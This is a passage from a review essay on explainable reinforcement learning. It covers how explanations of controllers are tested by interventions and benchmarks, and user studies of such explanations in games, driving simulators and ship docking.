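Cheng and colleagues also describe less direct tests. An attacker can use an explanation to choose when to disturb a controller. In one set of experiments, disturbing 10% of the time steps was enough to cut the reward substantially. Attacks worked better when guided by higher-fidelity explanations, which is decent evidence that such explanations locate real weak points, and also a reason to be careful about who receives them. Developers can also use explanations to improve the controller, by retraining it from the states marked as critical. But some early attempts made the controller too specialised in those states, so a repair can fail even when the explanation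 is right.

### What an intervention adds

Two explanations can contradict each other and still both fit every recorded action. Suppose that in every recorded docking, the ship's speed in metres per second equals its distance from the dock in metres divided by 100. One surrogate calculates thrust as 0.1 kN per metre of distance, and another as 10 kN for each metre per second of speed. At 50 metres the ship is moving at 0.5 metres per second, so both give 5 kN. The surrogates agree in every recorded state, and may also match the controller there, but one attributes the thrust to distance and the other to speed.

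To find out which surrogate is right, one can stop the simulated ship at 50 metres and check the controller's command. The first surrogate still predicts 5 kN there, and the second predicts 0 kN. More recordings of the same kind won't distinguish between them. Because this intervention changes only the speed, it separates a cause from something that merely accompanies it.

The best-known dispute about interventions in RL concerns *saliency maps*, which highlight the parts of an image that influence the controller. Milani and colleagues describe a version that blurs one area of a video game's screen at a time, measures how much the policy changes, and highlights the areas where blurring made a difference. People then look at the map and state a reason, such as "it has noticed the enemy".

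In *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2020), Akanksha Atrey, Kaleigh Clary and David Jensen tested claims based on saliency maps by changing the state of the game. Milani and colleagues report that Atrey, Clary and Jensen concluded that saliency maps are not enough to explain an RL controller, because the conclusions people draw from them are highly subjective. Milani and colleagues add that most such claims are either improvised after looking at a map or thought of beforehand and then supported with one. The criticism is now six years old, but Saulières finds that most methods that explain a single action by the importance of its inputs still use saliency maps.

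A docking camera shows the difference between a map and a causal test. Suppose the map highlights a moored boat and an engineer concludes that the ship slowed because of it. The map shows only that blurring those pixels changes the command. The engineer's claim is about a boat, and it predicts what would happen in other scenes:

- If the boat were gone, the ship would keep its speed.
- If the boat were on the other side of the approach and equally close, the ship would still slow.
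- If a patch of bright water replaced the boat, the ship would not slow.

A simulator can produce all three scenes as ordinary, unblurred images. If the ship also slows for the bright water, the map was accurate and the engineer's explanation was false. AXIS runs similar tests by removing a vehicle from a scene, and Manalu and colleagues ran them by erasing the object cited in a driving model's explanation.

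If removing an object doesn't change what the controller does, the object may still have played a part. Suppose two moored boats lie side by side and either would be enough to make the ship slow. The ship will still slow if one is removed, and only removing both would reveal their effect. The result of an intervention also applies only to the scene tested, so removing one boat doesn't establish how the controller treats boats in general.

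### Benchmarks and disagreement between methods

Methods are hard to compare if each research group uses its own tasks and measures. In 2022 Milani and colleagues called for two kinds of benchmark. One would compare explanations of a single type, such as decision trees, on the same tasks. The other would set a goal, such as making the controller predictable, and accept any type of explanation. They wanted people to take part in both.

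*XRL-Bench* (2024) provides a common software platform for such comparisons. It has separate components for the environment, the explanation method and the evaluation, so a researcher can change one and keep the others. A complete test, from collecting data to scoring the explanations, takes a few lines of code. Researchers also run their own comparisons. In a doctoral thesis, for instance, Huber used computational measures of fidelity to compare new and existing methods for explaining single decisions.

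It would be better still to know the right explanation beforehand. Milani and colleagues suggest including simple tasks, such as balancing a pole, in which a decision tree can represent the best possible policy. A method that can't find that tree has clearly failed. Saulières mentions a related proposal for classifiers, which is to generate the correct explanations along with the data and compare LIME's output with them. The drawback of using a known best policy is that a trained network may balance the pole in some other way, and the test would then penalize a method that described the network accurately.

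Methods can also disagree without any of them being wrong. Suppose a thruster command really is a simple formula:

$$u = 0.2\,d - 6\,v$$

where $d$ is the sideways distance in metres, $v$ is the speed in metres per second, and the command is in kilonewtons. The ship is 20 metres out and moving at 0.5 metres per second. In the states used for comparison, it is on average 18 metres out and moving at 0.1 metres per second.

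| Method | Distance | Speed | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope, as in LIME without rescaling | 0.2 | −6 | Speed |
| Contribution compared with zero, as in the docking trees | 4 kN | −3 kN | Distance |
| Contribution compared with the average, as in SHAP | 0.4 kN | −2.4 kN | Speed |

All three rows are correct, but they describe different things: how much the command changes per unit, how much each term contributes to it, and what makes this moment unusual. If a display shows only "most important: speed", the officer can't tell which of these it refers to. Agreement between methods is more reassuring when they don't share a weakness, such as testing impossible states.

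### What a high fidelity score leaves open

Fidelity is agreement with the controller, so it can't show that the controller is any good. A figure of "98% fidelity" is not a safety score, because if the network steers too close to moored boats, a faithful surrogate does too. A surrogate that kept a safe distance would look more sensible but have lower fidelity.

A score also applies only to the states tested. *From Approximation to Emergence* treats coverage as a requirement separate from faithfulness, because an explanation can hold on one part of a benchmark and fail elsewhere. Cheng and colleagues similarly warn that methods that find critical moments in previously collected runs have little basis for judging states those runs never reached.

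Even if an explanation matched the controller's behaviour in every possible state, it might not show how the controller works internally. Milani and colleagues give the example of methods that convert a network with a memory into a small diagram of states and transitions. The controller acts as if it were following the diagram, but its internal process is different. This may not matter to an officer who only wants to predict the next manoeuvre, but it matters to a developer who wants to repair the network, because the diagram contains none of the network's parts.

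Finally, a fidelity score doesn't depend on the reader. A printout of every weight in the Trondheim network, with the formula that combines them, would have perfect fidelity, but no officer could use it to predict the ship's next move.

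## Do explanations help people predict a controller or find its faults?

Only a test on people can show whether they can use an explanation. Researchers can ask participants whether they understood it, or set a task with a right answer and count how many succeed. The main experiments so far used RL-trained controllers, but in video games and small simulated worlds, and mostly with students and online volunteers.

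### Tasks with a right answer

Gyevnar and Towers collected tasks of this kind from earlier research and from practical uses of explanations. The table applies them to a docking ship.

| Task | What a participant might do | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the next action | Say whether the ship will turn, slow or hold its course | Can be easy to guess, is hard to set when thrust varies continuously, and reveals little about a manoeuvre with hundreds of actions |
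| Predict the goal | Pick the controller's overall goal from a list | Researchers must train a separate controller for each goal |
| Predict the sub-goal | Say whether the ship is lining up with the berth or waiting for another boat | Researchers have no agreed definition of a sub-goal |
| Find a change that alters the action | Say where a moored boat would have to be for the ship to keep its speed | Checking that a change is the smallest possible takes a lot of computation |
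| Complete a task together | Dock with the controller's help and receive a score | People may score well without the explanation |
| Avoid conflict | Work alongside the controller without getting in its way | Conflict is hard to measure |
| Answer quickly | Do any of the above against a clock | Times vary a lot for other reasons, and a quick answer may be wrong |

The task also limits which explanations researchers can test, because some explanations contain the answer. For example, "The ship is about to turn left" reveals the next action, and a counterfactual explanation usually answers the question about changes. Gyevnar and Towers therefore see some advantage in asking about sub-goals, which fewer explanations reveal.

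They also recommend including a group that receives no explanation. Even without an explanation, most people will predict that a ship heading straight for a wall will turn. In some experiments, a plain description of the next action could serve as the comparison, because it tells people what the controller will do but not how it decides.

### Asking people whether they understood

Many experiments adapt questionnaires from *Measures for explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2023). An earlier version, *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018), defines *explanation satisfaction* as how well users feel they understand the system. It separates this from *explanation goodness*, which independent researchers judge with a checklist. The satisfaction scale includes whether an explanation is understandable, useful and free of irrelevant details (Hoffman, 2019, slides). Participants typically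 rate their agreement with such statements from 1 to 5.

Someone could agree with every statement on a satisfaction questionnaire and still be wrong about where the ship will go. Ratings can also depend on who answers and how the question is worded. Hoffman and colleagues don't treat satisfaction as sufficient. They also cover tests of a person's *mental model*, meaning their picture of how the system works, and of how well people and the system perform together. Gyevnar and Towers object to researchers who claim success from ratings alone. They would still keep the questions, partly because people may not adopt an explanation they dislike, and partly because comparing people's confidence with their accuracy can show who is confidently wrong.

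### Predicting the next move

Early experiments mostly tested whether people could predict a controller's next action. In *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018), people predicted what a controller playing Pac-Man would do, and saliency maps helped them no more than plain screenshots.

Anderson and colleagues tested 124 people at Oregon State University, excluding computer science students and anyone who had taken an AI course. They built a simple war game in which the controller had to attack one of four objects at each of 14 decisions. Participants predicted each choice, then saw what the controller did, along with reward bars, saliency maps, both or neither. Because the explanations came after each prediction, they could help only with later ones.

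At the end, participants described how the controller made its decisions. Those who had seen both explanations gave significantly better descriptions than those who had seen neither. But no group's predictions improved over the 14 decisions. On three decisions, people with both explanations predicted worst and people with neither predicted best. Some tried to account for everything they had seen, while the others correctly guessed that the controller would attack the weakest enemy. The group with both explanations also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

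No group did better than the 25% expected from guessing when the controller's choice was counterintuitive, which is when an operator would most want an explanation.

The reward bars did expose a real fault. The controller predicted large penalties for damaging its own side, even when it was attacking an enemy. During training it had sometimes made random moves that hit friendly objects, and its estimates still included the risk of such moves. Only eight of the roughly 60 participants who saw the bars noticed the problem, and no one without the bars did, but a developer may need only one person to spot a fault.

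### Choosing which moments to show

Anderson and colleagues chose the situations themselves. In *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021) tested whether the choice of situations matters. They trained three Pac-Man controllers with different rewards. One was rewarded for the ordinary game score, one was rewarded only for eating power pills, and one received an extra penalty when a ghost caught it.

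The researchers showed 133 online participants short video summaries of each controller playing. Some summaries used random moments. Others used varied moments in which the controller's best action had a much higher $Q$ value than its second-best. The researchers had previously compared the best action with the worst, but these controllers had learned to ignore some joystick positions, so the lowest value could be meaningless. Half the participants also saw saliency maps on top of the video.

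Participants then chose the better player from each pair of controllers, with a 50% chance of guessing correctly.

| Video summary | Without saliency maps | With saliency maps |
|---|---|---|
| Random moments | 54% | 65% |
| Selected moments | 70% | 71% |

Without maps, selecting the moments made a significant difference. Selecting them also helped people identify the objects that mattered to each controller. The maps did not significantly improve performance on either task, although they may have helped a little when the moments were random. Most participants didn't mention the maps when justifying their answers.

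In pilot studies, a few people misread scattered highlights on the maps as a sign that the controller was using more information, when it hadn't learned what was important. The 19 participants who had taken an AI course or done AI research seemed to benefit more from the maps. Each group had only four or five of them, so this is a reason to test developers separately but only weak evidence that AI experience helps people use the maps.

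### Working out what a controller wants

Two controllers with different goals can make the same next move, so Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, tested whether people could identify the goal. They trained four Ms. Pac-Man controllers with different rewards:

- **Eat dots:** one point for each dot.
- **Eat energy pills and ghosts:** one point for each pill or ghost. A pill makes the ghosts edible for a while.
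- **Survive:** half a point for each time step alive.
- **Lose a life:** minus half a point for each time step alive, so the best strategy is to die quickly.

The researchers recruited 100 online volunteers. For each question, a volunteer saw a situation from the game with an explanation, chose one of the four goals and rated their confidence. Each volunteer answered four questions for each of four explanation methods, giving 400 answers per method. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

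| Explanation | Correct | Correct when "very confident" | Ease, out of 5 | Understanding, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video of the controller in a similar situation | 53.0% | 60.3% | 3.23 | 3.56 |
| Rewards it expects over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 35.5% | 2.61 | 3.01 |
| Its next action, described in words | 28.7% | 20.8% | 3.06 | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 24.4% | 2.72 | 3.23 |

Only the videos led to better accuracy than guessing for every goal, from 40.5% for eating dots to 69.3% for eating pills and ghosts. With the predicted rewards, accuracy was 50.5% for losing a life but little better than guessing for the other three goals. Losing a life was the only goal with negative rewards, so participants could recognise it by the minus sign.

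Participants who were given descriptions of the next action correctly identified survival as the goal 46.5% of the time. Some of this success probably came from the fact that they tended to guess survival, which they chose in 144 of their 400 answers, more than any other goal.

With saliency maps, the most common answer was wrong for all four goals. When the controller's goal was to die, people most often thought it was to eat dots. Towers and colleagues suggest that the parts of the screen people considered important for a given goal differed from those the network relied on. This fits the warning by Atrey, Clary and Jensen that people often draw unfalsifiable conclusions from saliency maps. However, the overall accuracy of 22.5% isn't clearly below chance, so the maps may have been uninformative rather than misleading.

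Participants' ratings were a poor guide to which explanations worked. They rated the described action almost as highly for understanding as the videos, though it led to about half as many correct answers. They found the predicted rewards hardest to use, but these came second for accuracy. When participants were "very confident" in their answers about the described action, they were right only 20.8% of the time, though there were just 48 such answers. A company that used a questionnaire to decide between the described action and the predicted rewards would probably choose the described action.

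The study has several weaknesses. Some participants found the survey or the explanations confusing, and the researchers included no attention checks after the opening questions. Every group received an explanation, though describing the action comes close to giving none. Towers had helped develop the two methods that did best. Because a video shows the controller playing, people might learn its goal from almost any clip. No group watched ordinary clips of the same length, so it is unclear how much it helped to choose clips of similar situations.

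### Finding a planted fault

Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, gave people a task closer to debugging. They trained controllers to make coffee in a simulated world that never changed, with strange ingredients such as lava so that participants couldn't rely on common sense. They then made the controllers fail by removing, moving or blocking an object. The researchers therefore knew the cause of every failure, unlike developers investigating a real fault.

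Their explanations come from a *world model*, a network that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. They added a second network that runs the prediction backwards. Suppose the robot should have collected milk but didn't. The first network predicts the state that collecting milk would have led to, and the second generates a picture of the state that should have preceded it. If this picture contains a cow and the real scene doesn't, the missing cow probably caused the failure.

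Seventy online volunteers watched videos of four failures and saw four snapshots from each. Thirty-seven of them also saw the generated pictures next to the snapshots. The volunteers named the cause by choosing one of four objects and one of four things that might have happened to it, so a random guess had a 1 in 16 chance of being right.

| Outcome | Without pictures | With pictures |
|---|---|---|
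| Found the cause: unnecessary object removed | 3.0% | 27.0% |
| Found the cause: essential object moved | 33.3% | 86.5% |
| Found the cause: essential object blocked | 27.3% | 62.2% |
| Found the cause: essential object removed | 42.4% | 83.8% |
| Found the cause: all four failures | 26.5% | 64.9% |
| Average time per failure | 3.68 minutes | 3.55 minutes |
| Satisfaction | Lower | Significantly higher |
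| Trust | Lower | Significantly higher |
| Mental workload | Higher | Significantly lower |

The difference in time could easily be due to chance. The large gain in accuracy is good evidence that an explanation can help people find a fault, because the study had a proper comparison group and a known right answer.

But the pictures made the task something like a spot-the-difference puzzle. They should work well if someone has moved a marker that a docking controller relies on, but less well if the designers have set the obstacle penalty too high, since nothing would look out of place. The researchers also included a snapshot of the moment each controller went wrong. In practice, a developer would first have to find that moment. Singh and colleagues made the controllers brittle on purpose, and a sturdier one might fail for subtler reasons.

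The increase in trust is harder to interpret, because everyone had just watched the controllers fail four times and the pictures didn't make the controllers any more reliable. People may have trusted them more because they could now tell when a failure was likely, which would be a sensible reason, or because the report looked helpful. The questionnaire answers can't be used to distinguish between these two reasons.

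### Judging whether a controller is safe

*xSRL* (Shefin, Le and colleagues, 2025) tested explanations intended to show whether a controller is safe. The controller had to reach a goal in a simulated space without hitting obstacles. In some runs, an attacker forced it to take harmful actions, and in others it faced the same attack with one of three safety methods. Two of the methods used a separate policy for safety, and the third trained the controller for safety and its task together.

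Participants saw one of three kinds of explanation. The first gave numbers for the expected task reward and expected risk at a single moment. The second was a diagram that grouped similar situations and showed which actions led from one group to another. The third, xSRL, added the numbers to the diagram. Where a separate safety policy existed, xSRL also marked whether an action served the task or safety.

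The study had 270 participants, 30 for each combination of explanation and safety method. They answered questions about what the controller would probably do when risk was high, why it acted as it did, and whether it would reach the goal safely. They also judged which of two controllers was safer.

| Explanation | Correct, unprotected controllers | Correct, protected controllers | Chose the safer controller |
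|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers for one moment | 48.1% | 68.9% | 70.0% |
| Diagram | 60.4% | 73.7% | 84.4% |
| Diagram with numbers | 60.4% | 77.4% | 81.1% |

The last column averages the results for the three safety methods. Adding numbers to the diagram made no difference for unprotected controllers and gained 3.7 percentage points for protected ones. Shefin and colleagues report no significance tests for these results, so that gain may well be due to chance. (Their separate breakdown by safety method also contains a figure of 40.2% that doesn't fit the averages and is probably a misprint.)

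Every group received an explanation, and participants had watched videos of an unprotected controller failing under attack and a protected one succeeding, so they could have picked the safer one from the videos alone. The diagrams also weren't very faithful, predicting the controller's actual action only about a third of the time when the safety methods were in place.

People also did worse on the unprotected controllers with each of the three explanations. Shefin and colleagues suggest that protected controllers were easier to understand because participants could see the risk rise and then fall after an action. When the risk stayed high, they found the reasoning harder to follow. If this also happens with real vehicles, operators would have more trouble following a controller's reasoning when the risk stays high.

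### What game players can tell us about operators

An officer who supervises a docking controller knows how ships move, receives training on the equipment and may use it for months. Towers and colleagues' volunteers spent a median of 14 minutes on the whole survey, which included four unfamiliar kinds of explanation. Some of their mistakes might disappear with practice. Personal characteristics such as age, education and knowledge of AI or the game together explained only about 22% of the variation in the volunteers' accuracy, but this is weak evidence about the effect of professional training.

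Success in a game may not carry over to real operation either. Participants in the coffee experiment spent more than three minutes on each failure, and Anderson and colleagues allowed at least eight minutes per decision, but an operator may have only a few seconds. The tasks also differ, because the officer already knows that the ship is supposed to dock and must decide whether to take over. Shymanski (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, cites an argument that neither ratings nor tests of mental models predict well how much an explanation will help a person and an AI work together. On that view, researchers should measure the team's performance directly.

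Still, there is a good case for these experiments, because researchers can plant a fault, know the right answer and compare several methods on hundreds of people without endangering anyone. Few shipping companies could spare 270 officers for a study. Officers are also experts on ships, not neural networks, so they may make the same mistakes with a saliency map as volunteers do. And it isn't obvious that people struggled with too much information because they lacked seafaring experience.

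Games are therefore useful for screening explanations. If people with plenty of time can't use an explanation to do better than guessing, its developers should have to show that training fixes the problem before they put it on a ship's bridge. An explanation that people can use should next be tested with officers in a ship simulator. Researchers could make a sensor overstate the distance to the quay by ten metres, give only some of the officers the explanation, and count the necessary takeovers each group misses and the needless ones it makes.

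## Do explanations help the people in and around autonomous cars?

Experiments with cars are closer to real operation than experiments with games, because events take seconds and most participants know how to drive. But the explanations are usually scripted, so these experiments show how people respond to explanations, not whether anyone could produce accurate ones for a car trained by RL.

### "Car is braking" or "Obstacle ahead"

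Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014), in *Why did my car just do that?*, put 64 university students in a driving simulator at Stanford. The students drove a 12-kilometre course themselves, but the car braked automatically when debris or a jaywalker suddenly appeared. The researchers had programmed the braking, so there was no learned controller to explain. (A car that only intervenes for a moment is at level 0 on the SAE scale, so "semi-autonomous", the researchers' own term, is generous.)

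About a second before the car braked, one group heard how it was about to act ("Car is braking"), another heard why ("Obstacle ahead"), a third heard both ("Car is braking due to obstacle ahead"), and a fourth heard nothing.

Drivers who heard a reason rated the car about 14% higher on a scale that combined how intelligent, helpful, dominant and reliable it seemed. Drivers felt best when they heard only the reason, and most anxious, annoyed or frustrated when they heard both messages. The printed averages for these feelings don't match Koo and colleagues' description of the scale, so this result needs some caution.

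The simulator also recorded six measures of driving, including collisions, speeding and missed stop signs. The messages made a significant difference to only one, the number of times the car strayed over the edge of the road. Drivers who heard only how the car was acting crossed the edge 2.8 times on average, compared with 1.1 times for those who also heard why. A reason alone made no difference compared with silence, although the paper's abstract credits reasons with better driving. The experiment suggests only that announcing the braking without a reason made people steer worse, and that adding the reason prevented this.

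Koo and colleagues think the bare announcement made drivers feel the car was in charge, so they became passive even about steering, which was still their job. That is plausible, but the experiment had only about 16 people per group and found a significant result on one of six measures. If the result holds, designers face an awkward choice, because the group that stayed on the road best also felt worst.

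A Stanford dissertation, *Design requirements for car-to-driver interaction in the context of semi-autonomous driving*, describes four experiments. Two used voice alerts in a simulator, and two used a visual display in a real car on public roads. It reports that alerts given in advance eased anxiety and increased drivers' alertness and trust, but that drivers couldn't process several messages at once.

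### Trust, anxiety and understanding

In *Potential of explanations in enhancing trust*, Ranjan, Kulkarni and Musharraf (2025) reviewed experiments with cars to see what designers of autonomous ships could learn from them. They found 25 relevant studies published between January 2015 and January 2023. Fourteen used full driving simulators and eight used videos filmed or animated from inside a car. The median sample was 40 people. The review sorts the cars by SAE level but not by type of controller, so readers can't tell from it how many of the explanations, if any, described a learned policy.

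| Outcome | Studies | Significant improvement | Improvement, not significant | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 14 | 7 | 6 | 1 found no effect |
| Preference for automated driving | 7 | 4 | 2 | 1 found no effect |
| Understanding | 6 | 5 | 0 | 1 improved, with no test reported |
| Anxiety | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 found a slight, non-significant rise |

Seven studies in the table found a significant improvement in trust, but in two of them the effect depended on the timing of the explanation or on how risky the situation seemed. Another of the seven concerned software for detecting intrusions, and its 30 participants experienced no automated driving. Counting studies also gives a study of eight people the same weight as one of 340. Most of the studies didn't report the size of the effect, so the table shows its direction but not whether it was large enough to matter.

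None of the 14 studies found that explanations reduced trust. That is good news only if the cars deserved the trust.

The review's evidence is weakest for anxiety. Ranjan and colleagues report four significant falls in anxiety in the text, but their results table contains only one. They also count the experiment by Koo and colleagues only under preference, although it measured anxiety too and drivers reported feeling most anxious with the message that gave the most information. Including that result would make the evidence that explanations calm people look even more mixed.

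Understanding improved in all six studies that measured it. Five of the six used questions that the researchers wrote for their own study, and some of these questions may have measured only whether people felt they understood. In the Ms. Pac-Man experiment by Towers and colleagues, that feeling was a poor predictor of accuracy.

In one of the trust studies, sixty pedestrians decided when to cross in front of an automated car, and some saw a display on its outside showing what it intended to do. The display did not raise trust significantly, but people who trusted the car more started to cross sooner. Crossing sooner saves time if the car is going to stop, but is dangerous if it isn't.

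The timing of an explanation seems to affect trust. Five studies compared explanations given at different moments. Four of them included explanations given after the event, and none of the four found these best for trust. Lionel Robert, a researcher at the University of Michigan, says in DBusiness' *Trust in autonomous cars increases when vehicles explain actions before executing* that explanations build trust only if people get them before the car acts. But he co-wrote at least three of the five studies, so they aren't independent confirmations of one another.

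In some of these experiments, the car announced its plan and usually gave the person five to ten seconds to accept or refuse it. This could suit overtaking but not an emergency stop, and one small study found that having to decide increased mental workload. Advance explanations are also harder to provide when a learned controller chooses a new action every second, because the car would have to predict its own behaviour as well as explain it.

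### Taking over

Trust and calm do little to help a driver whose car has failed to detect an obstacle. The review contains few measurements of what people did at such moments. Liu and colleagues studied partly automated driving with 30 participants, some of whom learned that the system might fail to detect hazards. When it did fail to act, these drivers reacted faster and steered more safely than the others.

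That explanation described the system's limits before anything went wrong. Giving this kind of explanation doesn't require access to a network's internal calculations, and a driver doesn't have to absorb it in an emergency. But someone has to discover the limits first, which can take a lot of testing for a learned controller.

Körber and colleagues told 40 people afterwards why the car had asked them to take over. The explanations improved understanding without raising trust. The data were about 15 times as likely if the explanations helped understanding as if they didn't, and about three times as likely if they had no effect on trust as if they had one (these ratios are called Bayes factors).

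In a simulator study of 38 people, Petersen and colleagues compared messages that gave drivers a clearer picture of the situation with messages that gave a poorer one. The clearer messages increased trust and understanding. Drivers also looked at the road less and did better at a second task on another screen. The researchers treated the reduced monitoring as a sign of trust. It would be a benefit in a car that can handle every situation, but a hazard at level 2, where the driver has to supervise throughout.

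The studies by Liu and by Petersen are too different to compare directly, but they suggest that a message about what the car has detected may encourage people to look away, while a warning about what it could miss prepares them to step in. Combining the two might work better than either alone, provided the result didn't take too much effort to follow. One study of 340 people found that explanations increased mental workload, while another of 32 found no significant change.

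Findings from students and volunteers may also not apply well to people who work with autonomous cars. A safety driver, who sits in a test car and intervenes when necessary, watches the same software for weeks and learns how it behaves. A remote assistant, who advises a car from a control centre when it gets stuck, usually joins after the car has stopped and needs to know why. Explanations given after the event, which did little for passengers' trust, may therefore be what the assistant needs.

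### Good driving with wrong explanations

Most of these experiments used correct explanations, but *What Did My Car Say?* (Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues, 2024) tested wrong ones. In the study, 232 people in the United States, with an average age of about 24, watched online videos from a driving simulator. Each video lasted 10 to 30 seconds and showed the car dealing with a situation such as a pedestrian in fog or a slow vehicle ahead, while a voice and a dashboard display explained its behaviour. The researchers wrote the explanations themselves rather than deriving them from a learned controller.

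Every participant saw nine situations three times each. The driving was identical, but the explanation changed. For a car braking for a pedestrian, the versions were:

- **Correct:** "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road."
- **Wrong reason:** "Braking, a cyclist is crossing the road."
- **Wrong action and reason:** "Merging right, a cyclist is crossing the road."

After each video, participants gave three ratings from 0 to 10 and said whether they would rely on the car in that situation or take control.

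| | Correct | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 6.4 | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| Comfort relying on the car | 4.6 | 3.5 | 2.7 |
| Confidence in the car's driving | 5.2 | 3.7 | 2.8 |
| Would rely on the car | 36.5% | 24.3% | 16.0% |

All the differences are statistically significant. The third row surprised Kaufman and colleagues, because the car drove equally well every time. They had even dropped three of the original 27 situations after finding small faults in the driving.

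Whether participants were wrong to lose confidence depends on which system produces the explanation. If the same perception system supplies both the driving and the explanation, calling a pedestrian a cyclist is evidence of a fault that could later affect the driving. If a separate surrogate model produces the explanation, the mistake may not be evidence of any problem with the driving. Kaufman and colleagues suggest showing riders separate indicators for the two systems, but warn that this would be misleading if the systems were connected. In driving models that state reasons, such as Alpamayo-1.5, the explanation and the driving are partly connected, so it is hard to know what a rider should conclude from a mistake.

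The content of the mistake also mattered. Some false actions would have caused a crash if the car had carried them out. These lowered satisfaction and confidence by nearly half a point more than harmless ones did, but had no detectable effect on the choice to take control.

Participants also rated how harmful and how difficult each situation was. They were less willing to rely on the car in more harmful situations and more willing in more difficult ones, perhaps because they doubted they could do better themselves. A wrong reason reduced comfort less when the potential harm was high and more when the driving was difficult. These findings are less certain than the main result because harm and difficulty had a correlation of 0.69 across only 24 situations, and a statistical model can easily assign opposite effects to two factors this closely correlated.

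The experiment had no group without explanations, so it can't show whether a wrong explanation is worse than none or a correct one is better. Participants also saw the same scene three times, which must have made the errors easy to notice.

Participants could check all the errors by looking. For example, they could see that a person the explanation called a cyclist was a pedestrian. With a learned controller, an explanation can describe the road correctly but give the wrong reason for the controller's action. Suppose the car brakes because of a shadow, and the screen reads "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing" because a pedestrian happens to be there. Passengers would presumably react as participants did to the correct explanations, with more comfort and more reliance. The experiment shows that people react badly to errors they notice, but passengers can't notice this kind of error, so their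 complaints won't reveal it.

Kaufman and colleagues advise designers to get the description of the action right before they work on the reason. Their data can't fully support this, because no version paired a wrong action with a correct reason. The advice also seems to conflict with Koo's experiment, where drivers steered worst when they heard an accurate description of the action with no reason. The difference may come from the tasks, since Koo's drivers had to keep steering, while Kaufman's participants only watched and imagined being passengers. *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems*, Kaufman's doctoral dissertation (2025), argues that designers shouldn't treat all people and situations as the same. It includes a simulator study of a third task, learning to drive a racing car with an AI coach, where both kinds of information helped but too much was overwhelming.

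### How people explain a car themselves

Another way to find out which explanations suit people is to ask them for some. Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, showed 54 people short animations of traffic seen from above and asked them to explain what a blue car did. There were 14 scenarios. In one, the car turns right past a building that blocks its view and then stops for pedestrians. The participants' answers fell under three prompts, apart from plain descriptions:

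- **Purpose:** the car acted "to obey traffic laws and maintain the safety of the pedestrians".
- **Mechanism:** two pedestrians waiting to cross influenced the car to stop.
- **Counterfactual:** without the pedestrians, the car would have carried on.

Another 382 people then rated the explanations without knowing which prompt had produced them. They preferred those written for the purpose prompt to the counterfactual ones. The more an explanation seemed to refer to the car's goals or intentions, the better they rated it, and this predicted the ratings better than anything else measured. Half the people who wrote explanations had been told that the blue car was self-driving, but they were just as likely as the others to write about what the car wanted or believed.

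This result doesn't necessarily count against the counterfactual methods that researchers have developed for RL. The people who wrote the explanations knew the car's destination but the raters didn't, so explanations that mentioned the goal gave the raters information they lacked. For the counterfactual prompt, the writers had to describe changes to the scene that would make the car act differently, which is a slightly different task from explaining what it did. Gyevnar and colleagues also cite experiments with a much simpler system, an algorithm that classified drivers as over or under the alcohol limit, in which people found counterfactual explanations more satisfying. Research of that kind has also found that counterfactuals help people predict what a system will do, which the traffic study didn't test.

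Another difficulty with giving people the purposes they like is that those purposes may be false. The blue car was an animation with no controller, so no explanation of its purpose could be wrong about what the controller was computing. An RL controller has a reward, which may not include the purpose a passenger would assume. A car trained only to avoid collisions and save time might stop for pedestrians at a crossing, but it would be false to say it stopped "to obey traffic laws". The reward-decomposition charts of Juozapaitis and colleagues could supply real purposes in such a case, but only those the designers had put into the reward.

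### Choosing the better of two explanations

Driving models that write text have made preference tests popular, because it is easy to show people two sentences and ask which is better. In *UniDrive*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on a learned model that takes in road video, describes the main hazard, draws a box around it and suggests what the driver should do. The model doesn't drive, so its text explains the scene rather than a controller's action.

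Twenty-five licensed drivers aged 20 to 32 compared UniDrive's explanations with those of an older model, Video-LLaMA, in 30 difficult scenes. They judged UniDrive's more useful in 74.7% of comparisons, more accurate in 76.8% and more trustworthy in 82.0%. Each criterion had 750 comparisons, so in at least 39 of them a driver trusted UniDrive's explanation more without judging it more accurate. Perhaps those explanations were more detailed or better written.

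The preference probably reflects a real improvement. On a separate test, UniDrive's boxes overlapped with the true hazards by 61% on average, compared with 43% for Video-LLaMA. But UniDrive's overlap was only 31% for small hazards. Also, being preferred to a weaker model is little evidence that anyone should act on its advice.

Gao and colleagues publish an example where following UniDrive's advice would be dangerous. A pedestrian is walking in the car's lane, some distance ahead. UniDrive generates a fluent sentence that leaves out the pedestrian. It correctly mentions a vehicle parked on the right, which it describes as dark, and advises the driver to move over slightly and pass.

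A preference score can easily hide such cases. Suppose two models explain the same 30 scenes. In 27, both explanations identify the right hazard, and everyone prefers the first model's because it gives more detail. In the other three, the first model's explanation leaves out a pedestrian that the second's includes, so everyone prefers the second. The first model wins 90% of the comparisons, yet a driver who relied on its explanations would be misled in three scenes, compared with none for the second model.

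Participants in a side-by-side test can also spot omissions by comparing the two explanations. If one mentions a pedestrian and the other doesn't, the difference prompts them to look again. A driver gets only one explanation, with nothing to show what it left out. To learn whether UniDrive makes driving safer, researchers would have to show each person one explanation or none, stop the video before the outcome, and ask whether to brake or carry on. They could then count wrong decisions separately for scenes in which the model missed the hazard.

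## Do explanations help ship officers and remote operators?

Ship's officers should be good judges of explanations because they hold professional certificates, know the COLREGs, and often have minutes to think when a driver would have seconds. But they are hard to recruit, so most of the studies are small and rely on simulators or pictures. None seems to have tested officers with an RL-trained controller, such as the Trondheim docking controller or Yoshioka and Hashimoto's collision-avoidance system. Most of the officers and students saw planners, rule-based advisers or mock-ups.

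### One route against two others

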